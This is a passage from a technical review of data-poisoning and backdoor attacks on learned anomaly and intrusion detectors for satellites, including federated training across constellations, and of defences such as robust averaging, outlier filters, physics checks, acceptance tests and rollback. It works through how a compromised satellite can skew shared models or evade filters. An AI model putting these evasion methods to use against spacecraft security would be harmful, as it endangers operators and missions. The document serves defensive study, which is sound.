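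A forecast can also be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong. When the input contains the trigger, a model could make a large error without reproducing the pattern, and that error would be enough to cause a false alarm in an anomaly detector.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed BackTime to get around both tests. TimeGuard then reached a distance of 30.6, less than before but still about twice that of an undefended model. The changes slightly weakened the attack, because making the poisoned windows less alike also makes the backdoor harder to learn.

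It is unclear whether TimeGuard would work on spacecraft data. The reverse test would probably miss backdoors like those in ESA's competition, where one copy of the trigger follows another and the past and future are equally easy to reconstruct from each other. The similarity test might discard too much normal telemetry, because a satellite repeats nearly the same temperatures and currents on every orbit. However, that test worked on road traffic data, which also repeats in daily cycles.

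TimeGuard cites TrojanScope, a proposed method for detecting backdoors in forecasting models, but TrojanScope's developers withdrew their paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference.

TimeGuard works during training, so an operator that receives a finished model from a supplier cannot use it. The operator could instead try fine-tuning the model on trusted telemetry to erase any backdoor without having to find it. Xiang and colleagues tested this on one type of model with three datasets. Fine-tuning on 5% as much data as the original training used removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect, and fine-tuning on 50% as much removed 86% to 95%. An operator with that much trusted data could do much of the training itself. Accuracy on normal data changed little in these tests, so the operator could not use it to tell how much of the backdoor was left.

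## What changes when many satellites train one detector together?

In federated learning, several participants train one shared model without sharing their raw data. In a constellation, each satellite would train a copy of the detector on its own telemetry or traffic and send only the new parameters to a ground station, which merges them and sends the result back. An attacker who controls one satellite can influence the detector on all of them. The ground station cannot filter the training data because it never receives them.

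### Why operators might share training

A typical satellite is in contact with the ground for only 5 to 15 minutes every 90 to 180 minutes (Kim, Svoboda and Lane, 2025, *Bringing Federated Learning to Space*), and Earth-observation satellites take far more images than they can send down in that time. The survey *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) gives two further reasons for training on board: the data may be sensitive, and models may need to adapt as seasons change and sensors age.

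The argument that sharing model updates instead of raw data saves downlink is weaker for telemetry than for images. Sixteen channels sampled once a second, at four bytes per value, produce about 5.5 megabytes a day. The reaction-wheel detector built by Capelli and colleagues has about two million parameters, or about 8 megabytes at the same precision, so a single update could use more downlink than a day of raw readings. Sharing updates makes more sense for a detector that monitors all the traffic passing through a communications satellite.

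Recordings of attack traffic are rare and private, so few operators have them to learn from. Busnel and Lavaur (2025), in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, describe how organisations can build an intrusion detector together without sharing their data. *Agentic Satellite-Augmented Low-Altitude Economy and Terrestrial Networks* (2025) argues for the same approach in networks that join satellites to ground equipment. An operator that has recorded an attack could then help the others recognise the next one without handing over the recording.

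Federated learning has already run in orbit, though not for security. *Building AI-Ready Data Systems for Space Life Sciences* (2026) describes a trial on the International Space Station that used data on how the heart responds to radiation. The model updates were merged on Earth. Despite delays and lost signals, the model was about as accurate as one trained centrally.

### Central, distributed and federated designs

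Schmitt and Lacoste (2025), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Security for Space AI Systems*, compare three ways to organise a constellation's security model.

| Design | Where training happens | Where the model runs | What satellites send down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Ground | Ground | Telemetry |
| Distributed | Ground | Satellites | Telemetry |
| Federated | Satellites | Satellites | Model updates |

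Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, not security data. Federated training took 3.6 times as long as central training to reach 70% accuracy with five satellites, and 13.2 times as long with 50. This comparison excludes the time needed to send the data to the ground, which can take days or weeks for satellite images. *OrbitalBrain*, a design that trains in orbit and balances raw-data transfers against model updates, reached its target accuracy 1.52 to 12.4 times faster than ground-based and federated alternatives.

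Schmitt and Lacoste also simulated how long a satellite in Amazon's Kuiper constellation would wait for a result. With a central model, a single satellite waited about 126 milliseconds, nearly all of it signal travel time. When 100 satellites shared the server, the wait rose to between 139 and 225 milliseconds, depending on how much the server could do in parallel. With a model on board, the wait was about 24 milliseconds regardless of the number of satellites.

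But the 24 milliseconds were measured on a desktop processor. On a satellite computer about five times slower, the advantage over a central model serving one satellite would be almost gone. And a tenth of a second matters little compared with the hour or more that a satellite without links to its neighbours may wait for its next ground contact. Speed is therefore a good reason to run a detector on board but not to train it there, since the distributed design also runs the model on board and would be just as fast as the federated one.

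Schmitt and Lacoste consider the central design the best short-term option but expect decentralised designs to do better later because they scale better. They rate the federated design as more secure than the other two, though they did not test its security. They list attacks specific to federated learning as an open problem.

Kim and colleagues studied whether satellites could train together. They simulated 768 combinations of training method, constellation and ground network, with up to 100 satellites and 13 ground stations. The satellites learned to recognise handwritten characters, and each had samples from different writers to mimic how data differs between satellites. Every method exceeded 80% accuracy if the satellites had enough contact. Better scheduling and links between satellites cut the training time for 100 satellites from three months to about ten days. Some small constellations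 with too few ground stations stayed below 60% even after three months.

The simulation had no attackers, but parts of its design would help one. At most ten satellites take part in each round, so a compromised satellite has roughly a tenth of the influence on any round it is selected for, even in a constellation of 100. The scheduler favours satellites that will soon be back in contact, and an outsider can predict which ones those are from their orbits. The basic method waits for every selected satellite to reply, so one that stays silent could delay training for all of them.

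### How one satellite can control the average

The usual merging rule, federated averaging, gives more weight to satellites with more data:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{m_t}\,w_{t+1}^{k},\qquad m_t=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of satellites in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that satellite $k$ sends back, and $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on. Averaging the models has the same effect as averaging the changes each satellite made to the previous shared model. These changes are the updates in the examples below.

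Suppose ten satellites have equal amounts of data. For one parameter, nine of them send an update of 0.1 and a compromised one sends −5. The mean is (0.9 − 5)/10 = −0.41, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, and about four times as far as it would with an update of 0.1. The attacker could also send a less conspicuous update of −0.9, which makes the mean zero and leaves the parameter unchanged.

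In central training, a satellite that supplies a tenth of the training set can falsify a tenth of the examples, and checks on the ground can reject physically impossible readings. In federated learning, an attacker who controls the same satellite can skip training and send any numbers. If the ground station accepts each satellite's own count of its examples, the attacker can also claim more weight. Claiming nine times as much data as each of the other satellites gives the attacker half the total weight, and the mean falls to −2.45.

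### Why a median helps, and what it throws away

The ground station can instead take the median of the ten updates, separately for each parameter. Here the updates are −5 and nine values of 0.1, so the median is 0.1. Changing the −5 to −5,000 would move the mean to about −500 but leave the median unchanged. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.1 here.

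Both rules fail if there are enough attackers. A trimmed mean that drops only one value at each end comes to about −0.54 when two attackers send −5. The median of ten withstands four such attackers but not five. Honest updates also vary in practice, so an attacker can shift the median slightly within the range of the honest values. Over many rounds, these small shifts could work like the gradual poisoning of a single detector.

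The median and the trimmed mean can also suppress updates from honest satellites. Suppose nine satellites share an orbit and send 0.1, while a tenth has longer eclipses and colder batteries and sends 0.6. The mean would be 0.15, but the median and the trimmed mean would both be 0.1, the same as if the tenth satellite had also sent 0.1. The shared model would keep raising false alarms about that satellite's batteries. Neither rule can distinguish an unusual orbit from an attack, because the ground station receives only the number.

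The same thing can happen to rare attack records. If only one operator has recorded a certain intrusion, that operator's update may be the outlier, and a median would discard the information that made sharing worthwhile.

One remedy is to train a separate model for each group of satellites in similar orbits. But an attacker can then gain a majority within a group by compromising fewer satellites, such as two in a group of three.

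Merging models in stages can also weaken the protection a median provides. The baseline methods in *FedOrbit* (2026), a study of satellites whose data differ, average the models within each orbit and then average the results across the orbits in contact with the ground. In a network of ten orbits with ten satellites each, a ground station might replace only the second average with a median. If honest satellites send 0.1, one attacker sending −5 in each of six orbits lowers those six averages to −0.41, and the median across orbits becomes −0.41. Six compromised satellites out of 100 are enough to do this, whereas a median over all 100 would have stayed at 0.1.

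### Label flipping

An attacker can use label flipping instead of inventing an update. A participant relabels its training examples, for instance marking attack records as normal or normal ones as attacks, and then trains as usual. Because the resulting update comes from real training, it tends to be less extreme than −5 and harder to pick out. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know the model's design or the other participants' data.

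Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) systematically studied label-flipping attacks on intrusion detectors for ground networks in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*. The damage ranged from severe to slight, depending on the training settings and the dataset. The attacks were hard to defend against when the participants' data differed, as it would between satellites in different orbits.

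Other experiments on ground data support this. In *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024) trained a detector for industrial control traffic on three to five small computers. One computer mislabelled 70% of its samples from six of the 11 traffic classes. Its own results were much worse, but the shared model ended only slightly below its normal accuracy of about 70%, and adding computers with correct labels reduced the harm. The team mentioned the median as a possible defence but did not test it.

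*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller effect on the shared detector. When one of three participants flipped 60% of its labels, its own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared detector's accuracy stayed stable. However, this system pools decision trees from all the participants instead of averaging parameters, so the other trees can outvote a bad tree, and the bad tree cannot distort their values. The result therefore provides little evidence about federated averaging.

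*Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023), which used the same public dataset, CICIDS2017, reports that a shared model was only 84.3% accurate under label flipping. A defence that compared the participants with each other and singled out the unusual ones raised accuracy to 97.1%.

As a rough limit, *WeiDetect* (2025) allows at most a third of the participants to be compromised, citing earlier work in which federated averaging broke down beyond that point. The attackers in *WeiDetect* can change only their training data and not the parameters they send, which may explain why this limit is so much higher than the one satellite in ten that reversed the average in the earlier example.

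An attack's visibility depends on its aim. Untargeted flipping changes labels across many classes to degrade the detector in general, which an operator can see in its overall accuracy. Targeted flipping relabels one kind of attack as normal so that the detector lets it through. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 records in a test set belong to the targeted class. If poisoning cuts the number detected from 95 to zero, overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. The 2020 study therefore also measured recall for each class, and found that targeted flipping mainly harmed the classes under attack. An overall figure as stable as the one in *BRFID* would not rule out a failure to detect one rare class.

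Shared training also gives an intruder a reason to poison a detector on a machine they already control. In *Entente* (2025), which uses logs from ground computer networks, a compromised participant adds false connections to its own logs so that the other participants will miss the attack's connections. An intruder trying to move from one satellite to its neighbour over a laser link could have the same motive.

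### SBFL-LEO's filter for satellite updates

*A Sharded Blockchain-Based Secure Federated Learning Framework for LEO Satellite Networks* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes SBFL-LEO, the best-documented defence designed for satellites. SBFL-LEO checks updates in orbit, so satellites don't have to wait for a ground contact. Ordinary "learner" satellites train the model, "miner" satellites check the results, and a head satellite in each cluster counts the miners' votes. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, stores the models and votes.

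A miner measures the cosine similarity between each learner's model and the shared model from the previous round. This is 1 minus the distance SatIQ uses to compare fingerprints, and it equals 1 when the two models point in the same direction. Honest models become more similar to the shared one as training settles, so a fixed cut-off would go out of date. SBFL-LEO instead uses the clustering method DBSCAN to group models with similar scores. Each miner merges the models in each group, trains each merged model briefly on its own data, and votes for the most accurate. Satellites outside the winning group lose reputation and eventually their place in the training.

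Wu and colleagues simulated 200 satellites, 20% of them malicious. The satellites learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, so the study did not test an intrusion detector. The malicious satellites sent poisoned models in rounds 5 to 15 and 25 to 50, but the paper does not explain how these models were altered.

With plain averaging, accuracy dropped by more than 50% during the first attack and did not recover during the second. SBFL-LEO reached 90% accuracy after about 22 rounds, while an earlier method that filtered models by cosine similarity alone took 32. In round 20, between the two attacks, SBFL-LEO's accuracy was within 1% of that of plain averaging with no attackers.

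With 120 satellites, the defence appears to use less energy than plain averaging (266 joules per round against 285), because the miners check models instead of training their own. But the paper's formula assumes that each miner makes only one check, which uses half the energy of normal training. During an attack, a miner may have to check two groups, which would cancel the saving. The constellation also loses whatever the miners could have contributed from their own data.

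The method may not protect an intrusion detector well. The accuracy test works for digits because every miner has labelled examples of all ten, but a miner that had never recorded a particular attack could not tell that a poisoned model had learned to ignore it. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so it cannot distinguish a model from a copy with every parameter multiplied by ten. The voting also requires more than half of the miners to be honest. Since satellites with a good reputation become miners, an attacker could make compromised satellites behave well until enough of them had been promoted.

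Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that uses satellite data to test poisoning of a federated intrusion detector, although a small study could easily have been missed. The simulated constellation that Kohli and colleagues built for CLIF would suit such an experiment because every satellite in it already runs its own detector. Lavaur and colleagues have released tools for repeating their label-flipping tests on other models and datasets.

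## Which defences keep poisoned data out of training?

A detector that is never retrained raises more false alarms as the spacecraft ages. For example, if bearing temperatures follow a normal distribution, a detector that flags readings more than three standard deviations from the mean will flag about 0.27% of them at first. Once wear has raised the mean by one standard deviation, the detector flags about 2.3% of readings, and when the increase reaches two standard deviations, it flags about 16%. Retraining on recent data brings the false alarm rate back to about 0.27%, but also raises the alarm limit. A reading 4.5 standard deviations above the original mean is now only 2.5 above the new one, so the detector accepts it.

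An attacker who slowly raises a channel's readings can produce the same pattern as wear. If the false readings match those that wear would have produced, no statistical test on that channel can distinguish poisoning from drift. The operator needs evidence from outside the channel, such as proof of who sent the readings or an independent measurement that agrees with them.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common standards for ESA, national space agencies and industry. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends regularly comparing the data a model receives in operation with the data used to test it, and investigating any drift. For security, the investigation needs to come before retraining, because an operator who retrains automatically whenever false alarms increase skips the step at which someone might notice an attack.

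### Proving where the data came from

Cryptographic authentication stops outsiders from forging telemetry and adds little data. A 16-byte code makes a 1,000-byte message 1.6% longer. But the code protects the message only until the station checks it, and the readings may then stay in an archive for years without that protection.

Hashes can extend the protection to the archive. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, and finding a different file with the same value is practically impossible. If $d_t$ is the telemetry from day $t$, the archive can calculate

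$$h_t=H(h_{t-1}\,\Vert\,d_t)$$

where $\Vert$ means joining the previous day's hash to the new data. Changing one reading from March then changes the hash for that day and for every day after it. Someone who controls the archive server could recalculate them all, so the operator has to keep a copy of the hashes on a system that the server cannot alter. The calculation takes a computer well under a second for a day of telemetry from 16 channels. Staff time is the larger cost, because people have to manage the keys and look into mismatches, some of which will come from legitimate corrections to the archive.

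ECSS also advises developers to know where their data came from and every operation applied to it. A record of this, called provenance, is most useful after false data is discovered. If investigators learn, for example, that a component has sent false readings since 3 March, they can look up which models trained on the data it has sent since then.

Signing data and recording its origin do not stop a source that is itself compromised. In the *Silent Subversion* experiment, a malicious component posed as the satellite's star tracker. If every component had its own key, ground operators could probably have detected the impostor, because it would have lacked the star tracker's key. But a star tracker running malicious software would sign its false readings with the correct key, and the archive would accurately record where they came from. Similarly, a signed label on an alarm identifies the analyst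 who gave it but does not prove that the analyst was right or honest.

### Filtering out unusual training data

An outlier filter removes training examples that differ too much from ones the operator trusts. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested this on two simple classifiers, one for telling spam from good email and one for telling handwritten sevens from ones.

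For each class, the filter measures how far each trusted example lies from the others and sets a distance threshold that 99% of them fall below. It then discards any new training example whose distance from the trusted examples in its class exceeds that threshold.

The attacker knew the classifier and its training data but did not try to evade the filter. In the main attack, a program adjusted each poisoned example to do as much damage as possible. The team also tried flipping the labels of randomly chosen genuine examples. The table shows the share of test cases the classifiers got wrong. At the 20% level, the attacker added 40 poisoned examples to 200 genuine ones for the spam test, and 160 to 800 for the digits.

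| Attack | No poison | 20% poison, no filter | 20% poison, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised examples, digits | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Optimised examples, spam | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Random label flips, spam | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The filter removed over 90% of the damage from the optimised attacks but less than half of the damage from the random flips. Optimised examples do the most harm when they lie far from genuine data, which makes them easy to spot. A genuine email with the wrong label often lies close enough to the trusted examples of its new class to pass. With the filter in place, the random flips therefore did more harm than the optimised attacks, so an attacker who expects a filter has reason to use less extreme examples.

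Paudice and colleagues describe the trusted data as a small, carefully checked fraction of the whole. In their experiments, however, they used as many trusted examples as genuine training examples. A mission that checked that much telemetry by hand could train on the checked data alone. The experiments don't show how well the filter works with a much smaller trusted set.

The filter needs far less computation if it compares each new example with only 20 trusted ones chosen at random, and this version performed almost as well as one that uses every trusted example. For the 850,000 windows used to train the reaction-wheel detector, and an assumed 10,000 trusted windows, the 20-example version would make 17 million comparisons instead of 8.5 billion. An older defence measures each example's effect by retraining the model without it, which would take 850,000 training runs.

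The loss of genuine data is harder to accept. A threshold at the 99th percentile discards about 1% of good examples, or some 8,500 windows here. This hardly mattered for the digits, where the error without poison rose from 3.7% to 3.9%. But the most unusual 1% of a satellite's telemetry will include rare manoeuvres and long eclipses. If the filter removes them, the detector will raise a false alarm whenever they recur. An engineer could review the rejected windows and restore the genuine ones, but at one minute per window this would take about 140 hours, though grouping neighbouring windows would shorten the work.

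Such a filter also helps an anomaly detector less than it helps a spam classifier, because the filter does much the same job as the detector. Gradual poisoning uses data that raise no alarm, so a filter trained on the same recent data will probably accept the poisoned data too.

Results on emails and digits may not carry over to time series, because most of the defences that the TimeGuard paper adapted to forecasting models gave little protection.

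### Checking readings against physics

Some telemetry makes claims that the ground can verify. A station can measure the distance to a satellite by sending a signal that the satellite returns. If the round trip takes time $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, then, after correcting for delays in the equipment, the distance is

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

If the telemetry puts the satellite 1,000 km from the station, a signal should take 6.67 milliseconds to reach it and return. A measurement of 6.80 milliseconds puts the satellite about 1,019 km away, so either the reported position is wrong or something has delayed the reply. An intruder who controls the satellite's radio could delay the reply to make the satellite seem farther away, but could make it seem closer only by predicting the signal and replying before it arrived.

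A single distance measurement only places the satellite somewhere on a sphere around the station. Measurements throughout a pass, or from a second station, rule out many more false positions. CLIF uses the same idea when it compares neighbouring satellites with their known orbits.

Physics can also help engineers separate drift from poisoning. Sunlight near Earth is about 7% stronger in early January than in early July, because the Earth is closer to the Sun. If a spacecraft's solar panels stay at the same angle to the Sun, their current should fall by 6% or 7% over those six months, and ageing cells might add a few percent. If the reported current falls by 20%, an engineer should find out why before the data enter a training set. The cause could well be an ordinary fault, but the detector should not be trained to treat a fault as normal either.

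How well a consistency check works depends on which data an attacker can falsify. For example, a battery that supplies 2 amperes through a 35-minute eclipse delivers about 1.2 ampere-hours. If its capacity is 10 ampere-hours, its charge should fall by about 12 percentage points. A reported fall of 5 points means that at least one reading is wrong. Malicious software on board could falsify the current and charge readings so that they agree, but it cannot alter the calculated eclipse time or the ground station's clock.

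Every check also needs a tolerance, because sensors are imperfect. If the battery check allows an error of 2 points, an attacker can shift the reading by up to 2 points without failing the check. Widening the tolerance to avoid false alarms lets the attacker shift the reading further. Engineers also have to write each check and update it when equipment ages or changes, which probably takes far more work than running it.

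A mission schedule can provide a similar check for logs, which have no equation of this kind. A log entry that records an unplanned command should not enter the reference collection just because an analyst has seen similar messages before.

### Limits on what the detector can learn

An operator can also limit in advance how far retraining may move a detector. In the toy example of gradual poisoning, the detector accepts points within a distance of 1 from its centre, and the attacker wants it to accept a target 3 away from the original centre. Suppose the operator excludes any training point more than 1.5 from the original centre. The centre is the average of the training points, so it cannot move by more than 1.5 either. The detector will then never accept a point more than 2.5 from the original centre, so the attack fails however long it lasts.

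The limit treats harmless drift the same way. When normal readings move beyond 1.5, the detector stops learning from them, and beyond 2.5 each one raises an alarm. An engineer then has to decide whether to move the limit, which takes time but prevents the detector from adapting further without a person's approval. Conventional alarm limits and bounds on an adaptive threshold work on the same principle.

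A less rigid defence is to limit how fast the centre can move. If each quarterly retraining can move it by at most 0.1, moving it by 2 takes at least five years. If the data drift faster than that, the detector will raise false alarms until an engineer intervenes.

Holding new data back before training allows time for other evidence of poisoning to appear. For instance, a supplier may disclose a break-in, or engineers may trace a strange image to a false attitude reading. However, the delay means the detector is trained on older data. If a normal temperature rises by 0.02 degrees a day, a 60-day delay makes the model's expected temperature 1.2 degrees too low. The delay does not protect against an intruder who remains undiscovered for longer than 60 days.

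Human approval works only if the reviewer has time and sees the right comparison. A plot of this month against last month can hide a slow change that would be obvious against the first year of the mission. If the operator retrains monthly, checking 1,000 channels for two minutes each takes about 33 hours, roughly a fifth of one person's working time. Reviewers could start with the channels that have changed most. The person who approves the new model should not be the one who labelled its data, so that a dishonest analyst cannot mislabel data and then approve the model trained on it.

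### Testing a retrained model

Before a new model goes into service, the operator can run it on a fixed set of recorded attacks and normal telemetry. With 200 recorded attacks, a fall in recall from 95% to 85% raises the number of misses from 10 to 30. Chance is a poor explanation for such a jump. If each attack independently had a 5% chance of escaping, the standard deviation of the number of misses would be

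$$\sqrt{200\times0.05\times0.95}\approx3.1$$

ECSS notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so some variation is normal. An operator can measure this variation by training several models on trusted data and comparing their results.

Smaller drops in recall are harder to judge. At a recall of 93%, the detector misses 14 attacks instead of 10, and that difference could easily be chance. If engineers compare each model only with the one before it, five such steps could raise the misses from 10 to 30 without any step looking suspicious, so they should also compare every new model with an early one that they trust.

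The greater weakness is that the test covers only the attacks in the set. If the 200 recordings contain password guessing, jamming and replayed commands, an attacker can train the detector to ignore a slow shift in star tracker readings without changing any test result. Engineers should also list the results by attack type, because a total can hide the detector's failure to catch one rare type, as with targeted label flipping.

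Few real attacks have been recorded, so operators would have to stage most of the set in a simulator, as ESA's security-monitoring team did. They can only stage attacks they have thought of. They should also test the model on normal manoeuvres and eclipses, because an attacker may want to cause more false alarms rather than fewer detections.

The test data must stay out of the attacker's reach. ECSS advises keeping the test set unmodified and preventing training data from leaking information into it. It also recommends using the set only once, to evaluate the best candidate. That is difficult for an operator who retrains every month. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test set, they are in effect training it on that set, so they need a supply of new recordings.

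Running the old and new models side by side for a while can reveal changes that prepared tests don't cover. The most useful events to review are those that the old model flags and the new one accepts, because retraining has taught the detector to ignore them. Suppose a detector receives 5,400 windows a day and drift has raised the old model's false positive rate to 1%. It will flag about 54 normal windows a day, and reviewing a month of them at two minutes each would take 54 hours. This is a lot of work, but engineers would spend it on the data in which drift and poisoning look alike.

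None of these tests replaces a separate search for backdoor triggers.

### Returning to an earlier model

If a poisoned model gets through, the operator needs an older one to restore. Keeping only the last three versions is not enough, because an attack that began eight months ago may have affected every model trained since. Old models and telemetry take up little space. The reaction-wheel model is about 8 megabytes, and its 16 channels produce about 2 gigabytes of telemetry a year if sampled once a second. The operator should also save the threshold, the labels and any reference collection, because restoring only the network's parameters would leave other poisoned parts in place. ECSS advises developers to store every division of the data into training, validation and test sets so that they can reproduce the whole process.

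Restoring an earlier model on a satellite can be slow. Sending 8 megabytes at 64 kilobits per second takes about 17 minutes, longer than many ground contacts last. Keeping the previous model on board would let operators restore it with one authenticated command, though malicious software on board might alter the stored copy.

Restoring the old model also brings back its false alarms. In the bearing example, a detector returned to the original mean after a drift of two standard deviations would again flag 16% of normal readings. The operator has to handle these alarms while engineers remove the suspect data and train a replacement, which they can do only if the provenance records show which data to remove.

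### What SPARTA and the European standards ask for

SPARTA's *SC-28*, a 2024 page on protecting stored information, includes a countermeasure called Machine Learning Data Integrity, or CM0049. It advises developers to block or detect poisoned data before training, on the grounds that a poisoned model is very difficult to repair. The entry suggests validity checks on the dataset, statistical analysis, manual analysis and regression testing, which repeats the same tests on successive versions. It leaves the operator to decide how much data to check by hand and how large a fall in a test result should stop a release.

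The European machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, offers advice, while requirements are set in the security standard. The handbook covers all software except the most critical class, on which lives may depend. Its basic checks include a mechanism to protect data from corruption during storage and processing. Training on board is out of scope because ECSS considers it unlikely in the near future. For anyone who tries it, the handbook suggests running health checks on the data in orbit or sending samples to the ground for review, though a sample could miss poison that affects only a few windows.

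ECSS's *Security in space systems lifecycles* (ECSS-E-ST-80C, July 2024), still listed as active in June 2026, requires cryptographic authentication and integrity protection on all communication links, in space and on the ground. A note allows other controls on the telemetry link if a risk analysis supports them and the person responsible for the mission's security risk accepts a high level of risk. A mission might reasonably decide that a few forged temperature readings would do little harm, but overlook that the same link supplies years of training data for a learned detector.

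The ECSS standard requires a risk analysis of whether integrity protection for stored data is needed and feasible, but it does not require the protection itself. It also requires operators to test all updates and verify their authenticity, and suppliers to verify the authenticity of components throughout the supply chain. A retrained model would presumably count as an update. But a model that the operator unknowingly trained on poisoned data would pass the authenticity check, so only the testing could catch it.

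The standard's review of source code for malicious content has a similar gap. A neural network's backdoor lies in its learned parameters, and the handbook acknowledges that inspecting code makes little sense for such models. ECSS also requires penetration tests, which may be more useful. Independent testers imitate an attacker before acceptance and during operation, and operators could add recordings of these attacks to the acceptance test.

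Firmer rules for machine learning may follow. The ECSS (2025) chart of standards includes ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, which covers machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation. ESA has also set up a project to extend the handbook, with anomaly detection in satellite telemetry as one of its three test cases.

### Where researchers have tested the defences

Defences have rarely been tested on space data. The trigger search in ESA's competition used real telemetry, but it examines a model after training, so it does not keep poisoned data out of the training set.

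| Defence | Evidence against poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and provenance | Recommended; cryptography is well established for other uses | Managing keys and records |
| Outlier filter | Tested on emails and handwritten digits | Trusted data; false alarms on rare events |
| Lower threshold or two detectors | Tested on water-plant data and artificial signals | Possibly more false alarms; more computing for a second detector |
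| Pausing learning when false alarms rise | Mathematical proof for a simple detector | The detector falls behind drift |
| Robust averaging of shared models | Tested on digits in a simulated constellation and on ground network data | Loses information from unusual satellites |
| Physics checks | Indirect: extra signals blocked some attacks in one water-plant study | Engineers' time |
| Delay, approval, acceptance tests and rollback | Mostly recommendations | Staff time; more false alarms during drift |

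The measures in the last row are ordinary engineering practice, and the need for some of them is clear without an experiment, since an operator can return to an old model only if they have kept it. An experiment could show how much poisoning the measures stop and how many hours of review that takes. The ESA benchmark would be a reasonable starting point because it contains years of real telemetry with known drift. Researchers could add gradual poisoning to part of it, give engineers both the altered and unaltered versions, and measure how often they approve the altered one.
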